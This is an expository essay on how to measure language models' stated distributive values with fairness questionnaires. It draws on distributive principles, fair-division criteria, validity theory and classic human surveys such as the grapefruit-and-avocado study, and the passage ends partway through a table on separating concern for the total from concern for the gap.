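# Measuring the stated distributive values of language models with questionnaires: method and validity

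## What a fairness questionnaire asks and what would make it valid

A fairness questionnaire is a set of questions about how to divide money, goods or burdens among people. Economists and psychologists have long asked people such questions, and researchers now ask them of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers treat the answers as a sign of the model's stated distributive value, which is the principle for dividing benefits or burdens that a respondent's answers express, whether or not the respondent acts on it. This matters because people have begun to consult models on decisions that leave some better off than others, such as medical triage.

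For example, a researcher tells a model that two strangers, Ana and Ben, are about to receive some money, and asks which division is fairer: $50 each, or $80 for Ana and $40 for Ben. The model answers "50 and 50".

A model could choose the equal division for several reasons. The most natural reading is that it favours equality. A respondent who cares only about whoever ends up with less would also choose it, because that person gets $50 instead of $40. Another respondent might like the extra $20 in the unequal division but reject it on a guess that Ben would refuse. A respondent with no view might have learned that fair-minded people say "50 and 50".

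A researcher needs more than one question to tell these respondents apart. If the alternative to 50 and 50 is $75 for Ana and $55 for Ben, the respondent who values equality still chooses 50 and 50, but the one who cares most about the worst-off person switches to the alternative. If the researcher adds that Ana and Ben have already agreed to accept either division, the respondent who worried about Ben's reaction no longer has a reason to avoid 80 and 40.

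### Six principles and one case

A distributive principle is a rule for ranking divisions from better to worse. Philosophers have defended many such principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* separately discusses strict equality, John Rawls's difference principle, and principles based on welfare or desert, among others. Six principles matter most for questionnaires, and a single invented case can distinguish all six.

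Ana and Ben have finished a job together, and a fund will pay them in one of six ways. Outside donors top up some payments more than others, so the totals differ. Ana did three quarters of the work. She needs $40 to get through the month, and Ben, who has medical bills, needs $80.

| Ana | Ben | Total | Principle that ranks it first | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | Equality | There is no gap between them |
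| 55 | 75 | 130 | Maximin | The worse-off person has 55, more than in any other row |
| 30 | 120 | 150 | Greatest total | No other row adds up to as much |
| 90 | 30 | 120 | Desert | Pay matches work, three to one |
| 40 | 80 | 120 | Need | Only this row covers both people's needs |
| 35 | 105 | 140 | Guaranteed minimum of 35 | It has the largest total among rows where nobody falls below 35 |

Ana and Ben would each have more at 55 and 75 than under the equal division. Under maximin, the best division is the one in which the worst-off person has the most, so 55 and 75 ranks above the equal division. Maximin closely resembles Rawls's difference principle, and researchers who study models often call it Rawlsian, though the label fits only loosely. Rawls's principle is part of a social contract theory of justice, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* discusses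 as justice as fairness. He meant it for the basic institutions of a society, not for splitting a payment between two people.

The principles of desert and need can rank divisions only if the case includes the facts they depend on, such as who did the work in the case of desert. This limits what many existing studies can show. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared how models and people divide treasure among pirates, and they acknowledge that their criteria leave out need, merit and prior disadvantage. Answers in such a study therefore can't count for or against those principles.

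The choice of a respondent who favors a guaranteed minimum depends on where they set the floor. If the floor is $30 or less, they choose $30 and $120, as would someone who wants the greatest total. If it is anywhere from $36 to $55, they choose $55 and $75, the maximin division. Their choice is distinctive only when the floor lies between those ranges, so a researcher who has not varied the worst-off person's amount in small steps will probably mistake them for someone who holds one of the other two principles.

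### Criteria for goods that people value differently

In most discussions of these questionnaires, efficiency means the size of the total benefit. Economists also speak of Pareto efficiency, which is different. A division is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Of the six divisions in the table above, all except 50 and 50 are Pareto efficient, including some with quite small totals.

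Research on models often uses the term, and much of that research borrows its criteria from fair division, the study of how to share out things that people value differently and often cannot split. Two more criteria come from the same field. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's bundle than their own. It is equitable if everyone values their own bundle equally, or as nearly equally as the goods allow. Let *v*ᵢ(*A*ⱼ) be the value that person *i* puts on person *j*'s bundle. Envy-freeness requires *v*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*A*ⱼ) for every pair of people, so it compares the values one person puts on two bundles. Perfect equitability requires *v*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ) = *v*ⱼ(*A*ⱼ) for every pair, so it compares the values two people put on their own bundles.

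*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives a small example in which the criteria conflict. It has three goods and two people, whom we can again call Ana and Ben. Ana values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana, value to Ben | Criterion satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45, 40 | Envy-free |
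| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35, 35 | Equitable |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | Maximin, Pareto efficient |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80, 40 | Greatest total, Pareto efficient |

In the top row, neither Ana nor Ben would swap, because Ana values Ben's good at only 20 and Ben values hers at 35, less than the 40 he has. But good 3 is wasted. In the equitable row, each has exactly 35, but Ana would gladly trade for good 1, and good 2 is wasted. The bottom row has the 80 and 40 from the opening question. Ben envies Ana in that row because he values her two goods together at 60.

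When two people divide money and each just wants more of it, the envy-free, equitable and equal divisions are all 50-50, because any gap causes envy and equal amounts cause none. A finding that models prefer envy-free allocations of treasure therefore does not show how they would divide cash.

Han and colleagues also use proportionality, which requires that each of *n* people receive at least 1/*n* of the total value as that person sees it. In one of their questions, the model is one of four pirates and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to it, out of a treasure worth $236. The share is proportional because it exceeds $59, a quarter of $236. The model must say whether it finds the share acceptable.

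### What the answers are supposed to reveal

Researchers who give a model a fairness questionnaire may want to identify the principle the model states, the principle that best describes its choices, or the principle it would apply when acting. A model could write that the worst-off should come first, choose the larger total in most of a long series of choices between two divisions, and then equalise everyone's pay when put in charge of a payroll. These findings would not contradict each other, because each concerns a different one of the three principles.

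The usual vocabulary has only two terms, stated and revealed preferences. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) define stated preferences as the explicit principles a model gives in reply to abstract prompts, and revealed preferences as the patterns in its decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the scenarios were hypothetical, and that a model told it controls a runaway trolley does not plausibly take the choice to be real. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to carry out the one they chose. Those tasks had nothing to do with fairness, but the objection applies equally to fairness questionnaires, since nobody receives Ana's $80. A series of such answers can show which principle best describes a model's hypothetical choices, but not necessarily what the model would do with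 real money.

Even just describing a model's choices assumes that they are consistent. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this for financial risk by having twelve models choose between investments described by expected return and riskiness. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected options that were worse in every respect. But moving an option to a different place in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third, plainly inferior investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These shifts changed actual choices only when the model was nearly indifferent between the options. Fairness choices may not behave the same way, but if they do, the least reliable answers are those where the model finds two divisions almost equally good.

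A more serious problem is that the principle may change with the question. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When a model was shown only its own share and asked whether it was acceptable, its reasoning was mainly about proportionality in 75 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the allocation. When it was shown every bundle and asked whether to keep its own or swap, its reasoning was mainly about its own gain in 65 to 97% of cases where the allocation was not envy-free. These percentages are approximate because another language model labelled the reasoning. Even so, a researcher who had asked only one of the two questions would have been confident in an incomplete account of what these models treat as fair.

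*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than a questionnaire can to measuring the principle a model applies when acting. Fish and colleagues had 16 models manage a company, assigning four workers to tasks over 30 rounds. Giving the largest tasks to the most productive workers raised revenue but made pay unequal, while equalising pay reduced revenue by roughly 30%. The instructions named both goals without weighting them. On a scale from 0 for equality to 1 for revenue, 15 of the models scored below 0.35, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69. The models also ran the company with one goal at a time, which let Fish and colleagues check that low scores did not come from an inability to raise revenue. The company and its workers were simulated, so the study did not observe how a model would distribute real wages.

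### The forms a question can take

A rating item is a statement, such as "A fair society looks after its worst-off members first," that the respondent answers on a scale, for example from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Such items are easy to write and score, but they don't make the respondent choose between principles. A respondent can strongly agree that people should get equal shares, that hard workers should get more and that the needy should come first, without saying which principle takes priority when they conflict. Models have even agreed with contradictory statements. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, cites a study in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

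A forced choice, like the opening question, requires the respondent to pick one of the listed options, so it exposes conflicts that rating items let a respondent avoid. But it also produces a winner when the respondent may have no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of abstract values and allowed them to reply that the two were equal or that it depended. Models gave one of these replies in 48 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model, and a forced choice would have turned each of those replies into a ranking.

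Vignettes are short case descriptions whose details the researcher varies. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 vignettes they had written about patients with rare diseases. Each ended in a choice between two medically defensible steps. All the models put justice ahead of the other principles of medical ethics, such as the patient's benefit and the patient's own wishes. Zhao and colleagues had divided justice into meeting the greatest need, correcting disadvantage, sharing resources equally and producing the most benefit overall, and the models overwhelmingly favoured equal sharing over need. Without this division, a reader who thinks of justice as care for the sickest would have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion.

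In an open allocation task, the respondent constructs the division without a menu that could hint at the answer, but it has to find a suitable division before it can propose one. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's problems, a single allocation gave everyone exactly equal value. People proposed it in 32.6% of their responses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, proposed it once in 100 attempts, but chose it more than 80% of the time when it appeared on a menu. The model may have favoured equality but been unable to work out how to achieve it, or the menu may have drawn its attention to a consideration it would otherwise have ignored. The models' explanations lend some support to the first account, since they describe giving goods one at a time to whoever values them most, which rarely produces equality. Newer models calculate much better, so the gap between open and menu responses may well have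 narrowed.

With all four forms, the researcher must decide what stake the respondent has in the outcome. Han and colleagues made the model a recipient. In most other research on models, including most of Hosseini and Khanna's problems, the model is an impartial spectator who divides benefits among others and receives none.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which answers stay the same when irrelevant features of the test change. Lin distinguishes stability when the same questions are repeated, agreement between differently worded versions, and agreement among items meant to measure the same quality. Repeating questions is less informative for a model than for a person, because a model should give identical answers to identical prompts if the researcher switches off the randomness in its output. Han and colleagues treated repeated runs of some of their models as uninformative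 for this reason. Rewording is a harder test. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences.

An average can hide inconsistency between runs. In Fish and colleagues' company scenario, every run of Claude 4.1 Opus scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, and its mean of 0.19 could be mistaken for a settled leaning towards equal pay.

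Even perfect reliability would not show that a questionnaire measures fairness. A model that answers "50 and 50" to every wording because people approve of that answer is perfectly reliable. The questionnaire also needs construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended quality, which psychologists call the construct.

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Suppose a model picks the equal split in 36 of 40 questions. One researcher concludes that the model will usually pick equal splits in similar questions, a second that it values equality, and a third that it will divide a clinic's budget equally among patients. The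 first conclusion needs little more than a reliability check. The second requires evidence against every other explanation of the 36 answers, and the third requires evidence about how the model acts. Because the same score can support the first conclusion but not the other two, it makes no sense to call the questionnaire itself valid or invalid.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the classic statement of this view, Messick (1995) argues that validity is a property of what scores mean, and that scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as the items. A scale that has worked well with people therefore has to be validated from scratch for a language model, as Lin argues at length. Messick also named two ways an interpretation can fail. The test may miss part of the construct, as a fairness questionnaire does if it leaves out work or need, or its scores may reflect something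 extra, such as skill at arithmetic.

In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject the view that validity is a matter of interpretation. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On their account, favourable correlations don't help if the model has no distributive value for the questionnaire to detect. This objection does not affect the modest prediction about similar questions, which presupposes no inner attribute. It is a serious objection to the claim that a model values equality, and one way to test that claim is to change the value and see whether the score follows. Buchanan and Foster did something similar for risk by training an open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched the targets. So a trained disposition can drive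 scores of this general kind, but whether a model without such training has a comparable disposition about fairness remains open.

### Confounds

A confound is something other than the value under study that could produce the same answer. The following ones recur in fairness questionnaires.

- Concern for the total can pass for concern about fairness, because a respondent may favour the more equal division only in the belief that money does more good in the hands of whoever has less.
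- A feasibility belief, meaning a view of whether people could bring about or sustain a division, may lead a respondent to reject 80 and 40 as unworkable without thinking it unfair.
- Work incentives, the effects of a division on how much people produce, may lead a respondent to turn down equal pay in the expectation that people would work less under it.
- A calculation error can make a respondent choose a division that its own principle ranks second.
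- Social desirability bias shifts answers towards what the respondent thinks others approve of.
- The wording, the order of the options and the role that the researcher assigns can tip an answer even when they have no bearing on what is fair.

Arithmetic can sometimes show how strong a confound would have to be to explain an answer. Suppose a respondent wants the greatest total wellbeing and thinks that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of money, so that a dollar does twice as much good for someone with $40 as for someone with $80. This respondent chooses $80 and $40 over $50 and $50, because comparing sums of logarithms amounts to comparing products, and 80 × 40 is 3,200 while 50 × 50 is 2,500. Within the family of curves that economists ordinarily use, a respondent who wants the greatest total wellbeing would choose $50 and $50 only if they thought a dollar did more than about nine times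 as much good at $40 as at $80. Concern for total wellbeing could therefore explain the model's answer to the opening question only if combined with a rather extreme view of how quickly money loses its value.

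## What surveys of people show about measuring fairness

Economists and psychologists ran into many of these problems when surveying people, decades before anyone questioned a language model. Their data show that answers about fairness can shift a lot when a researcher changes a detail that seems minor.

### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who cannot trade afterwards. Both men value the fruit only for a nutrient, vitamin F, and want as much of it as possible. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind.

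Avocados are useless to Jones, so a respondent who cares only about vitamins gives all 12 to Smith. If Jones gets *x* grapefruit, he absorbs 100*x* milligrams. Smith absorbs 600 from the avocados and 50 × (12 − *x*) from the remaining grapefruit, which comes to 1,200 − 50*x*. The two amounts are equal when 150*x* = 1,200, so Jones gets 8 grapefruit and each man absorbs 800 milligrams. This is also the maximin division, because a ninth grapefruit for Jones would reduce Smith's amount to 750, and with only seven Jones would absorb 700. Their combined total is 1,200 + 50*x*, which rises as Jones gets more grapefruit, so a respondent who wants the greatest total gives him all 12.

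Of the 163 respondents, 82% chose to give Jones 8 grapefruit. Yaari and Bar-Hillel then gave other groups the same fruit and the same numbers with a different story. In the tastes version, Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith likes both equally and would pay up to $0.50 a pound. In the beliefs version, nobody knows how much vitamin the fruits contain. Jones is convinced that a grapefruit has 100 milligrams and an avocado none, and Smith that each has 50.

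| Jones gets | Smith gets | Benefit to Jones, to Smith | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600, 600 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600, 900 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800, 800 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900, 750 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
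| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200, 600 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

Benefits are measured in milligrams in the needs version, in the milligrams each man believes he gets in the beliefs version, and in the cents he would pay in the tastes version, assuming each fruit weighs a pound. The arithmetic is identical in all three. Yet the most popular answer is the maximin division in the needs version, by a huge margin, and the division with the greatest total benefit in the tastes version.

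A single fairness score can therefore depend more on the researcher's choice of stories than on the respondents. Suppose a researcher asks ten such questions and reports how often respondents choose the maximin division. People like these would score about 77% if nine questions were about needs and one about tastes, but about 33% if one were about needs and nine about tastes. Each person answered only one version, so the data do not show how many individuals would have switched. But the versions went to people arbitrarily, so chance differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain gaps this large.

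Yaari and Bar-Hillel also reduced the amount of the vitamin Smith absorbed from each fruit. At 20 milligrams, an equal division of the vitamin gave Jones 4 grapefruit and each man 400 milligrams, and again 82% chose it. At 9.1 milligrams, an equal division gave Jones 2 grapefruit and each man about 200 milligrams, and support fell to 38%. Another 27% gave Jones 6 grapefruit and Smith everything else, so Jones got 600 milligrams and Smith got 164.

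These results show roughly how much Jones had to gain, relative to Smith's loss, before most respondents gave up full equality. Each grapefruit moved from Smith to Jones gives Jones 100 milligrams and takes 50, 20 or 9.1 from Smith, depending on the version, so Jones gains two, five or eleven times what Smith loses. Most respondents still protected Smith at five to one, but at eleven to one most no longer insisted on full equality. These answers are consistent with giving the worse-off person strong but limited priority. A researcher who had asked only the original question would have reported near-unanimous support for maximin. When the question was about tastes, few respondents protected Smith. When the price he would pay fell from $0.50 to $0.20, the share choosing the equal-benefit division dropped from 28% to 6%.

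Even the 82% doesn't show whether respondents favoured maximin or equality, because in every needs version the division that is best for the worse-off man also gives both men the same amount of vitamin. A respondent who wanted equality, and preferred more to less among equal divisions, would have chosen the same division as someone who followed maximin. Without the 800–800 option, their answers would have differed. If the options were 600–600, 900–750 and 1,200–600, equality would favour 600–600, maximin 900–750, and the greatest total 1,200–600.

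The beliefs version has its own confound. A third of respondents ignored the men's beliefs and split everything evenly, but given those beliefs, both men would prefer a division that gives Smith all the avocados and Jones nine grapefruit. Some respondents who thought beliefs irrelevant may have rejected the even split for that reason. Yaari and Bar-Hillel therefore wrote a case without this problem. A man leaves $1,000 to two sons who are not on speaking terms. Reuben is sure that the estate is worth $1,200, and Simeon is sure that it is worth $800. If Reuben gets $600 and Simeon gets $400, each thinks he got half. Of 62 respondents, 48% chose this split and 52% chose $500 each. The share who ignored beliefs was therefore about half, up from a third, but the new story may not be the only reason, because at least some of these respondents came from Yaari's lecture audiences, who had more training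 in economics.

In another version, both men again had health needs and the achievable pairs of benefits were the same as in the original question, but Jones now needed vitamins from both fruits and Smith needed only the one in avocados. Support for 800–800 fell to 37%, while 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. A design error left out the 900–750 option, though only 8% had chosen it before. Yaari and Bar-Hillel concluded that a theory based only on how well off each person ends up is probably inadequate. One reason may be that people who chose 1,200–600 were splitting the one contested fruit evenly, with no interest in the total. That division gives each man 6 avocados and gives Jones all the grapefruit, which do nothing for Smith.

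Most of the respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980, who had five minutes to answer the question at the end of their entrance examination. Yaari and Bar-Hillel acknowledged that an examination might make people look for a correct solution instead of consulting their sense of justice, but relaxed lecture audiences gave similar answers. Language models may be more likely than people to solve the fruit problem as a mathematics exercise, since it looks a lot like the exercises developers train them on.

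### How much inequality people want

Respondents needed no knowledge of the world to divide the fruit, but answers about wealth or pay in a real country depend partly on what the respondent thinks the country is already like.

In *Building a Better America*, Norton and Ariely (2011) surveyed 5,522 Americans in December 2005. They first showed people pairs of unlabelled pie charts and asked which country they would rather join if they were assigned a random place in its distribution. About 92% preferred a chart based on Sweden to one of the United States, including 90% of George W. Bush voters. The finding is easy to misquote because the American chart showed wealth while the Swedish one showed income. Norton and Ariely used income for Sweden because its wealth is also very concentrated and would have made a weaker contrast.

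Norton and Ariely then asked respondents what percentage of American wealth each fifth of the population owned, from richest to poorest, and what percentage each should own. The richest fifth actually owned about 84%. On average, respondents estimated its share at 59% and said it should be 32%. Rich and poor, men and women, and supporters of both parties all wanted a more equal distribution than they thought existed, but none of these groups wanted full equality.

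Eriksson and Simpson (2012), in *What do Americans know about inequality?*, suspected that asking for percentages had produced this egalitarian ideal. Most people cannot add up the wealth of a fifth of the population, so they may start from the obvious figure of 20% for each group and adjust too little, an effect known as anchoring. The original instructions had also explained that 20% each would mean perfect equality. Eriksson and Simpson instead asked for the average wealth of a household in each fifth. Since every fifth contains the same number of households, the ratio between the richest and poorest groups must be the same in either format.

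The 249 people who described their ideal gave very different answers in percentages and in averages. Their percentages implied that the richest fifth should have 4 times as much as the poorest fifth, and their averages implied 50 times as much. These two ratios are not quite comparable, because the first comes from mean percentages and the second from median dollar amounts. But when each person's two answers are compared, 82% of people expressed a more equal ideal in percentages than in averages.

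The best evidence for anchoring came from topics unrelated to justice. Eriksson and Simpson asked people to estimate teachers' salaries and visits to web pages, and the percentage format hid most of the difference in inequality between the two. People's answers in percentages implied top-to-bottom ratios of about 5 for salaries and 9 for web visits. When the same people answered in averages, the ratios were 2.4 for salaries, which are fairly equal, and 1,100 for web visits, which are extremely unequal.

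In a final study, 300 people answered in both formats and then had the contradiction explained to them. A majority, 58%, admitted they had not seen the connection. Another 18% claimed to have been consistent, although their answers conflicted as badly as everyone else's. When asked which ratio was closer to their real ideal, 57% chose 50 to 1 and the rest chose 4 to 1. This narrow majority is weak evidence that the averages had captured people's true view.

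Norton and Ariely (2013) replied in *American's desire for less wealth inequality does not depend on how you ask them* that people wanted less inequality than they believed existed, whichever format they used. The study of 300 people supports this. When people answered in percentages, the typical estimate of the current ratio was about 20 and the typical ideal was 4, a fivefold cut. When they answered in averages, the figures were 250 and 40, roughly a sixfold cut. The ideal ratio therefore differed tenfold between formats, but the proportional cut people wanted was nearly the same. Norton and Ariely also offered an alternative to the anchoring explanation. Percentages have to add up to 100, so one group's gain is another's loss, which may bring equality to mind in a way that dollar averages, which have no ceiling, do not.

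Questions about pay have a similar problem. The International Social Survey Programme asks people in dozens of countries what the head of a large company and an unskilled worker earn, and then what they should earn. Researchers divide the ideal salary for the company head by the ideal salary for the worker to get the ideal pay ratio. An earlier analysis found that this ratio was almost the same for people who strongly agreed that income differences were too large (4.7) and people who strongly disagreed (4.8).

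Pedersen and Mutz (2019), in *Attitudes Toward Economic Inequality*, thought that this agreement was an illusion. One respondent might believe that bosses earn 20 times as much as workers, and another that they earn 6 times as much. If both say the ideal is 5 times, the first wants a drastic cut and the second is nearly content.

Pedersen and Mutz reanalyzed data from 23,096 people in 40 countries. Political leaning and the opinion that income differences are too large together explained less than 1% of the variation in ideal pay ratios. Adding the ratio that each respondent believed to exist raised this to 48%. They estimate that respondents who believe the current ratio is twice as large tend to give an ideal ratio about 47% higher. The errors also ran mostly in one direction, so a larger sample would not remove them. Among people who agreed that income differences were too large, 10% gave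 salaries that contradicted their opinion, compared with 69% of those who disagreed.

A correlation cannot prove anchoring, since people might believe that existing pay is roughly what jobs deserve. So Pedersen and Mutz also ran an experiment with 577 Americans. Some gave salaries in dollars, and others said how many times a worker's pay a chief executive should earn. Within each format, some people estimated current pay first, some gave their ideal first, and some received the true figures before giving an ideal. The typical ideal ratio, converted back from logarithms, was about 9 when people answered in dollars and 30 when they answered in multiples. Switching the order of the questions made no reliable difference, so reordering them may not prevent anchoring. Supplying the true figures raised the typical ideal from between 11 and 15 to about 30.

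They judged each version of the question by how well its answers correlated with answers to 25 worded questions about inequality. The correlation was 0.34 when everybody had received the true figures, and 0.12 or 0.13 otherwise. A shared starting point therefore helps, although 0.34 is still modest. Besides removing noise, the true figures can change people's views, since someone who learns that executives earn far more than they had supposed may sensibly revise their idea of what such a job is worth. Published pay figures are probably already in a language model's training data, so a researcher who supplies none cannot assume that the model starts without an anchor.

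### Disliking inequality and disliking unfairness

Neither the wealth questions nor the pay questions specified how the people at the top got their money. Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued in 2017 that this omission has misled researchers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Study finds people are bothered by economic unfairness, not inequality*, they cited laboratory studies, cross-cultural research and experiments with young children as evidence that "people prefer fair inequality over unfair equality". On this view, someone who objects to a very unequal country may not object to unequal wealth itself.

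Bloom discussed the alternatives in an earlier Atlantic essay, *People Don't Actually Want Equality*. People may resent the causes of inequality, such as the luck of having rich parents, or fear its consequences, such as crime or damage to democracy. Above all, he wrote, they worry that the poor have too little, which is different from objecting that others have more. Each of these concerns would lead a respondent to choose the more equal pie chart. A researcher can separate them by adding facts to the case, such as whether the gap came from longer hours or inheritance, and that the poorest person in the country lives comfortably.

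Not everyone accepts the contrast between fairness and equality. In the discussion under *The poverty of psychology* (2017), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Chris Bertram pointed out that an egalitarian such as G. A. Cohen could want one worker to receive $50 more than another to make up for a harder job, so that their lives as a whole would be equal. Another commenter found it unremarkable that psychologists use "equality" to mean equal income. On Bertram's view, a respondent who rejects equal pay when one job is harder has not necessarily rejected equality, so the researcher has to specify what is supposed to be equal before counting the answer for or against it.

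The word "fair" is also ambiguous, because people who support merit can disagree about what it requires. *What Is Fair?* (2024), a large experiment in the United States, treats merit as two principles, equal pay for equal performance and higher pay for better performance, which cannot always both be satisfied. Suppose an employer has one bonus that cannot be split, and two of three workers tied for the best result. Giving the bonus to one of them pays equal performers unequally, but withholding it leaves both with no more than the worker they outperformed. Respondents differed widely over which principle mattered more, and many gave up substantial sums of their own money to uphold the one they preferred. Republican supporters leaned towards rewarding better performance. A questionnaire that measures only support for merit would put all these people in the same category.

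### Whether popular answers say anything about justice

Philosophers and economists have also argued over whether respondents' views matter for a theory of justice. Elster (1995), in *The Empirical Study of Justice*, sorts research on justice into descriptive, explanatory and normative work, and holds that the link between empirical findings and normative conclusions is more complicated than the philosopher Michael Walzer allowed. A questionnaire first of all describes what respondents think, and the dispute is over what other conclusions it can support.

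The political philosopher David Miller relies heavily on popular beliefs to confirm a theory of justice, because philosophers who use only their own reflection disagree with one another and have no protection against their own biases. The economists James Konow, Wulf Gaertner and Erik Schokkaert have also used carefully controlled questionnaires to test theories of justice. Yaari and Bar-Hillel linked their work to what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a process of adjusting principles and judgements to each other until further changes would do more harm than good. They tested theories against people's judgements, but accepted that a good enough theory may eventually justify rejecting some of those judgements.

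Sceptics argue that survey respondents have barely thought about the question, that they understand it in different ways, and that even a unanimous answer would show only what is popular. The political philosopher Adam Swift has examined how considerations like these lead philosophers and survey researchers to regard each other's work as irrelevant.

The complaint about unreflective answers applies to some questions more than others. Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave the beliefs version of the fruit problem to 44 economists and economics students, who had several weeks to consider it. More than half still chose 8 grapefruit for Jones, so time and training did not change the pattern. Answers about wealth ratios were much less stable, since a single paragraph of explanation led most people to reject the figure of 4 to 1. People's answers seem more reliable when they judge a small, fully described case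 than when they put a number on a whole economy.

People's answers depend on how the question is worded. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, observe that asking what is "fair" tends to draw answers about equality and helping the needy, whereas asking people which society they would like to live in also leads them to consider the size of the total. Their own study asked a third question, what a decision-maker should do. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, answers sceptics by using public opinion only for judgements about cases, where many of the usual problems of method are milder. She adds that the public's judgements have an advantage over philosophers' because prior commitment to a principle has not influenced them. Language models lack this advantage because their training text includes philosophers' writing.

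A researcher can establish that a respondent favours maximin without showing that maximin is correct, so the objection that popular views may be wrong doesn't apply to measuring those views. It does apply when someone marks a model down for departing from the public's answers. Of the 122 people who answered the tastes version, 35% chose the division with the greatest total and 28% chose the equal-benefit division, so it would be odd to call a model unfair for choosing equal benefit.

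Yaari and Bar-Hillel acknowledged that they had no evidence of how their respondents would divide real fruit, but argued that stated judgements are more relevant than behaviour to a theory of justice. That may be right for philosophers, but stated judgements are of little help in predicting conduct, since people readily break their own rules when money is at stake. Czarnik's *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* reports a laboratory experiment with Polish students in which low earners pushed their partner's pay below the level they had themselves called fair in 23 of 29 games.

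### Design rules for any respondent

The following rules apply whether the respondent is a person or a language model.

- State why the recipients differ, and vary that reason while the numbers stay fixed. In *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, a companion to the fruit study, the recipients differed in at most one respect, which is a good model to follow. Report the results for needs, tastes and beliefs separately.
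- Work out which option each principle ranks first before running the study. Gates and colleagues needed a statistical model to separate principles partly because, in most of their cases, several principles favoured the same option.
- Raise the cost of following a principle in steps until respondents abandon it, and report where that happens.
- Print what each recipient ends up with beside every option, as Yaari and Bar-Hillel did, so that respondents need little or no arithmetic.
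- Ask for any quantity in two logically equivalent formats. If only the direction of the answer survives the change, claim only the direction.
- Give every respondent the same facts about the current situation. Then repeat the question with different facts in an invented country, to see how far the ideal follows them.
- Say how any existing inequality arose, what exactly is to be equal, and whether the people with least have enough.
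- Choose between "just", "fair", "should" and "would prefer", and do not pool answers to questions that use different ones.
- When two answers conflict, explain the conflict, ask again and keep both sets of answers. Allow the reply that neither was right, which Eriksson and Simpson did not offer.
- Write new cases for language models, with new goods and new numbers. The fruit problem has been in print since 1984, and a model may simply reproduce the published result.

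## Separating concern for fairness from concern for the total

A respondent choosing whether to give Ana and Ben $50 each or give Ana $80 and Ben $40 has to weigh an extra $20 in total against a $40 gap. Someone who chooses the equal split may dislike the gap intensely, or may dislike it only a little and care even less about the total. A single answer can't distinguish these two cases, and more answers don't help if every question offers the same trade-off.

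### Changing the total and the gap separately

Researchers often analyse such choices with a logit model, which gives each feature of a division a weight and converts the weighted differences between two options into the probability of choosing one of them. Suppose each extra dollar in the total adds *a* to a division's attractiveness, and each extra dollar in the gap subtracts *b*. The log-odds of choosing 80 and 40 over 50 and 50 (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second) are then 20*a* − 40*b*.

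One respondent, Rosa, has weights of 0.05 on the total and 0.04 on the gap. Her log-odds of picking 80 and 40 are 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, so she picks it about 35% of the time. Another respondent, Sam, has weights of 0.01 and 0.02 and picks it equally often, because his log-odds are 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. But Rosa would accept $1.25 of extra gap for each dollar added to the total, while Sam would accept only 50 cents.

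More questions don't help if the total always rises by half as much as the gap, and a researcher can easily write such a questionnaire by accident. Suppose the alternatives to 50 and 50 are 65 and 45, 80 and 40, and 95 and 35. The gaps vary widely, but in all three Ana gains three dollars for each dollar Ben loses. The log-odds then equal (*a*/2 − *b*) times the rise in the gap, and *a*/2 − *b* is −0.015 for both Rosa and Sam. More questions of this kind can make the estimate of that number more precise, but they can't reveal *a* or *b*.

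The solution is to include questions in which the total and the gap change in other proportions.

| Alternative to 50 and 50 | Change in total | Change in gap | Rosa picks it | Sam picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
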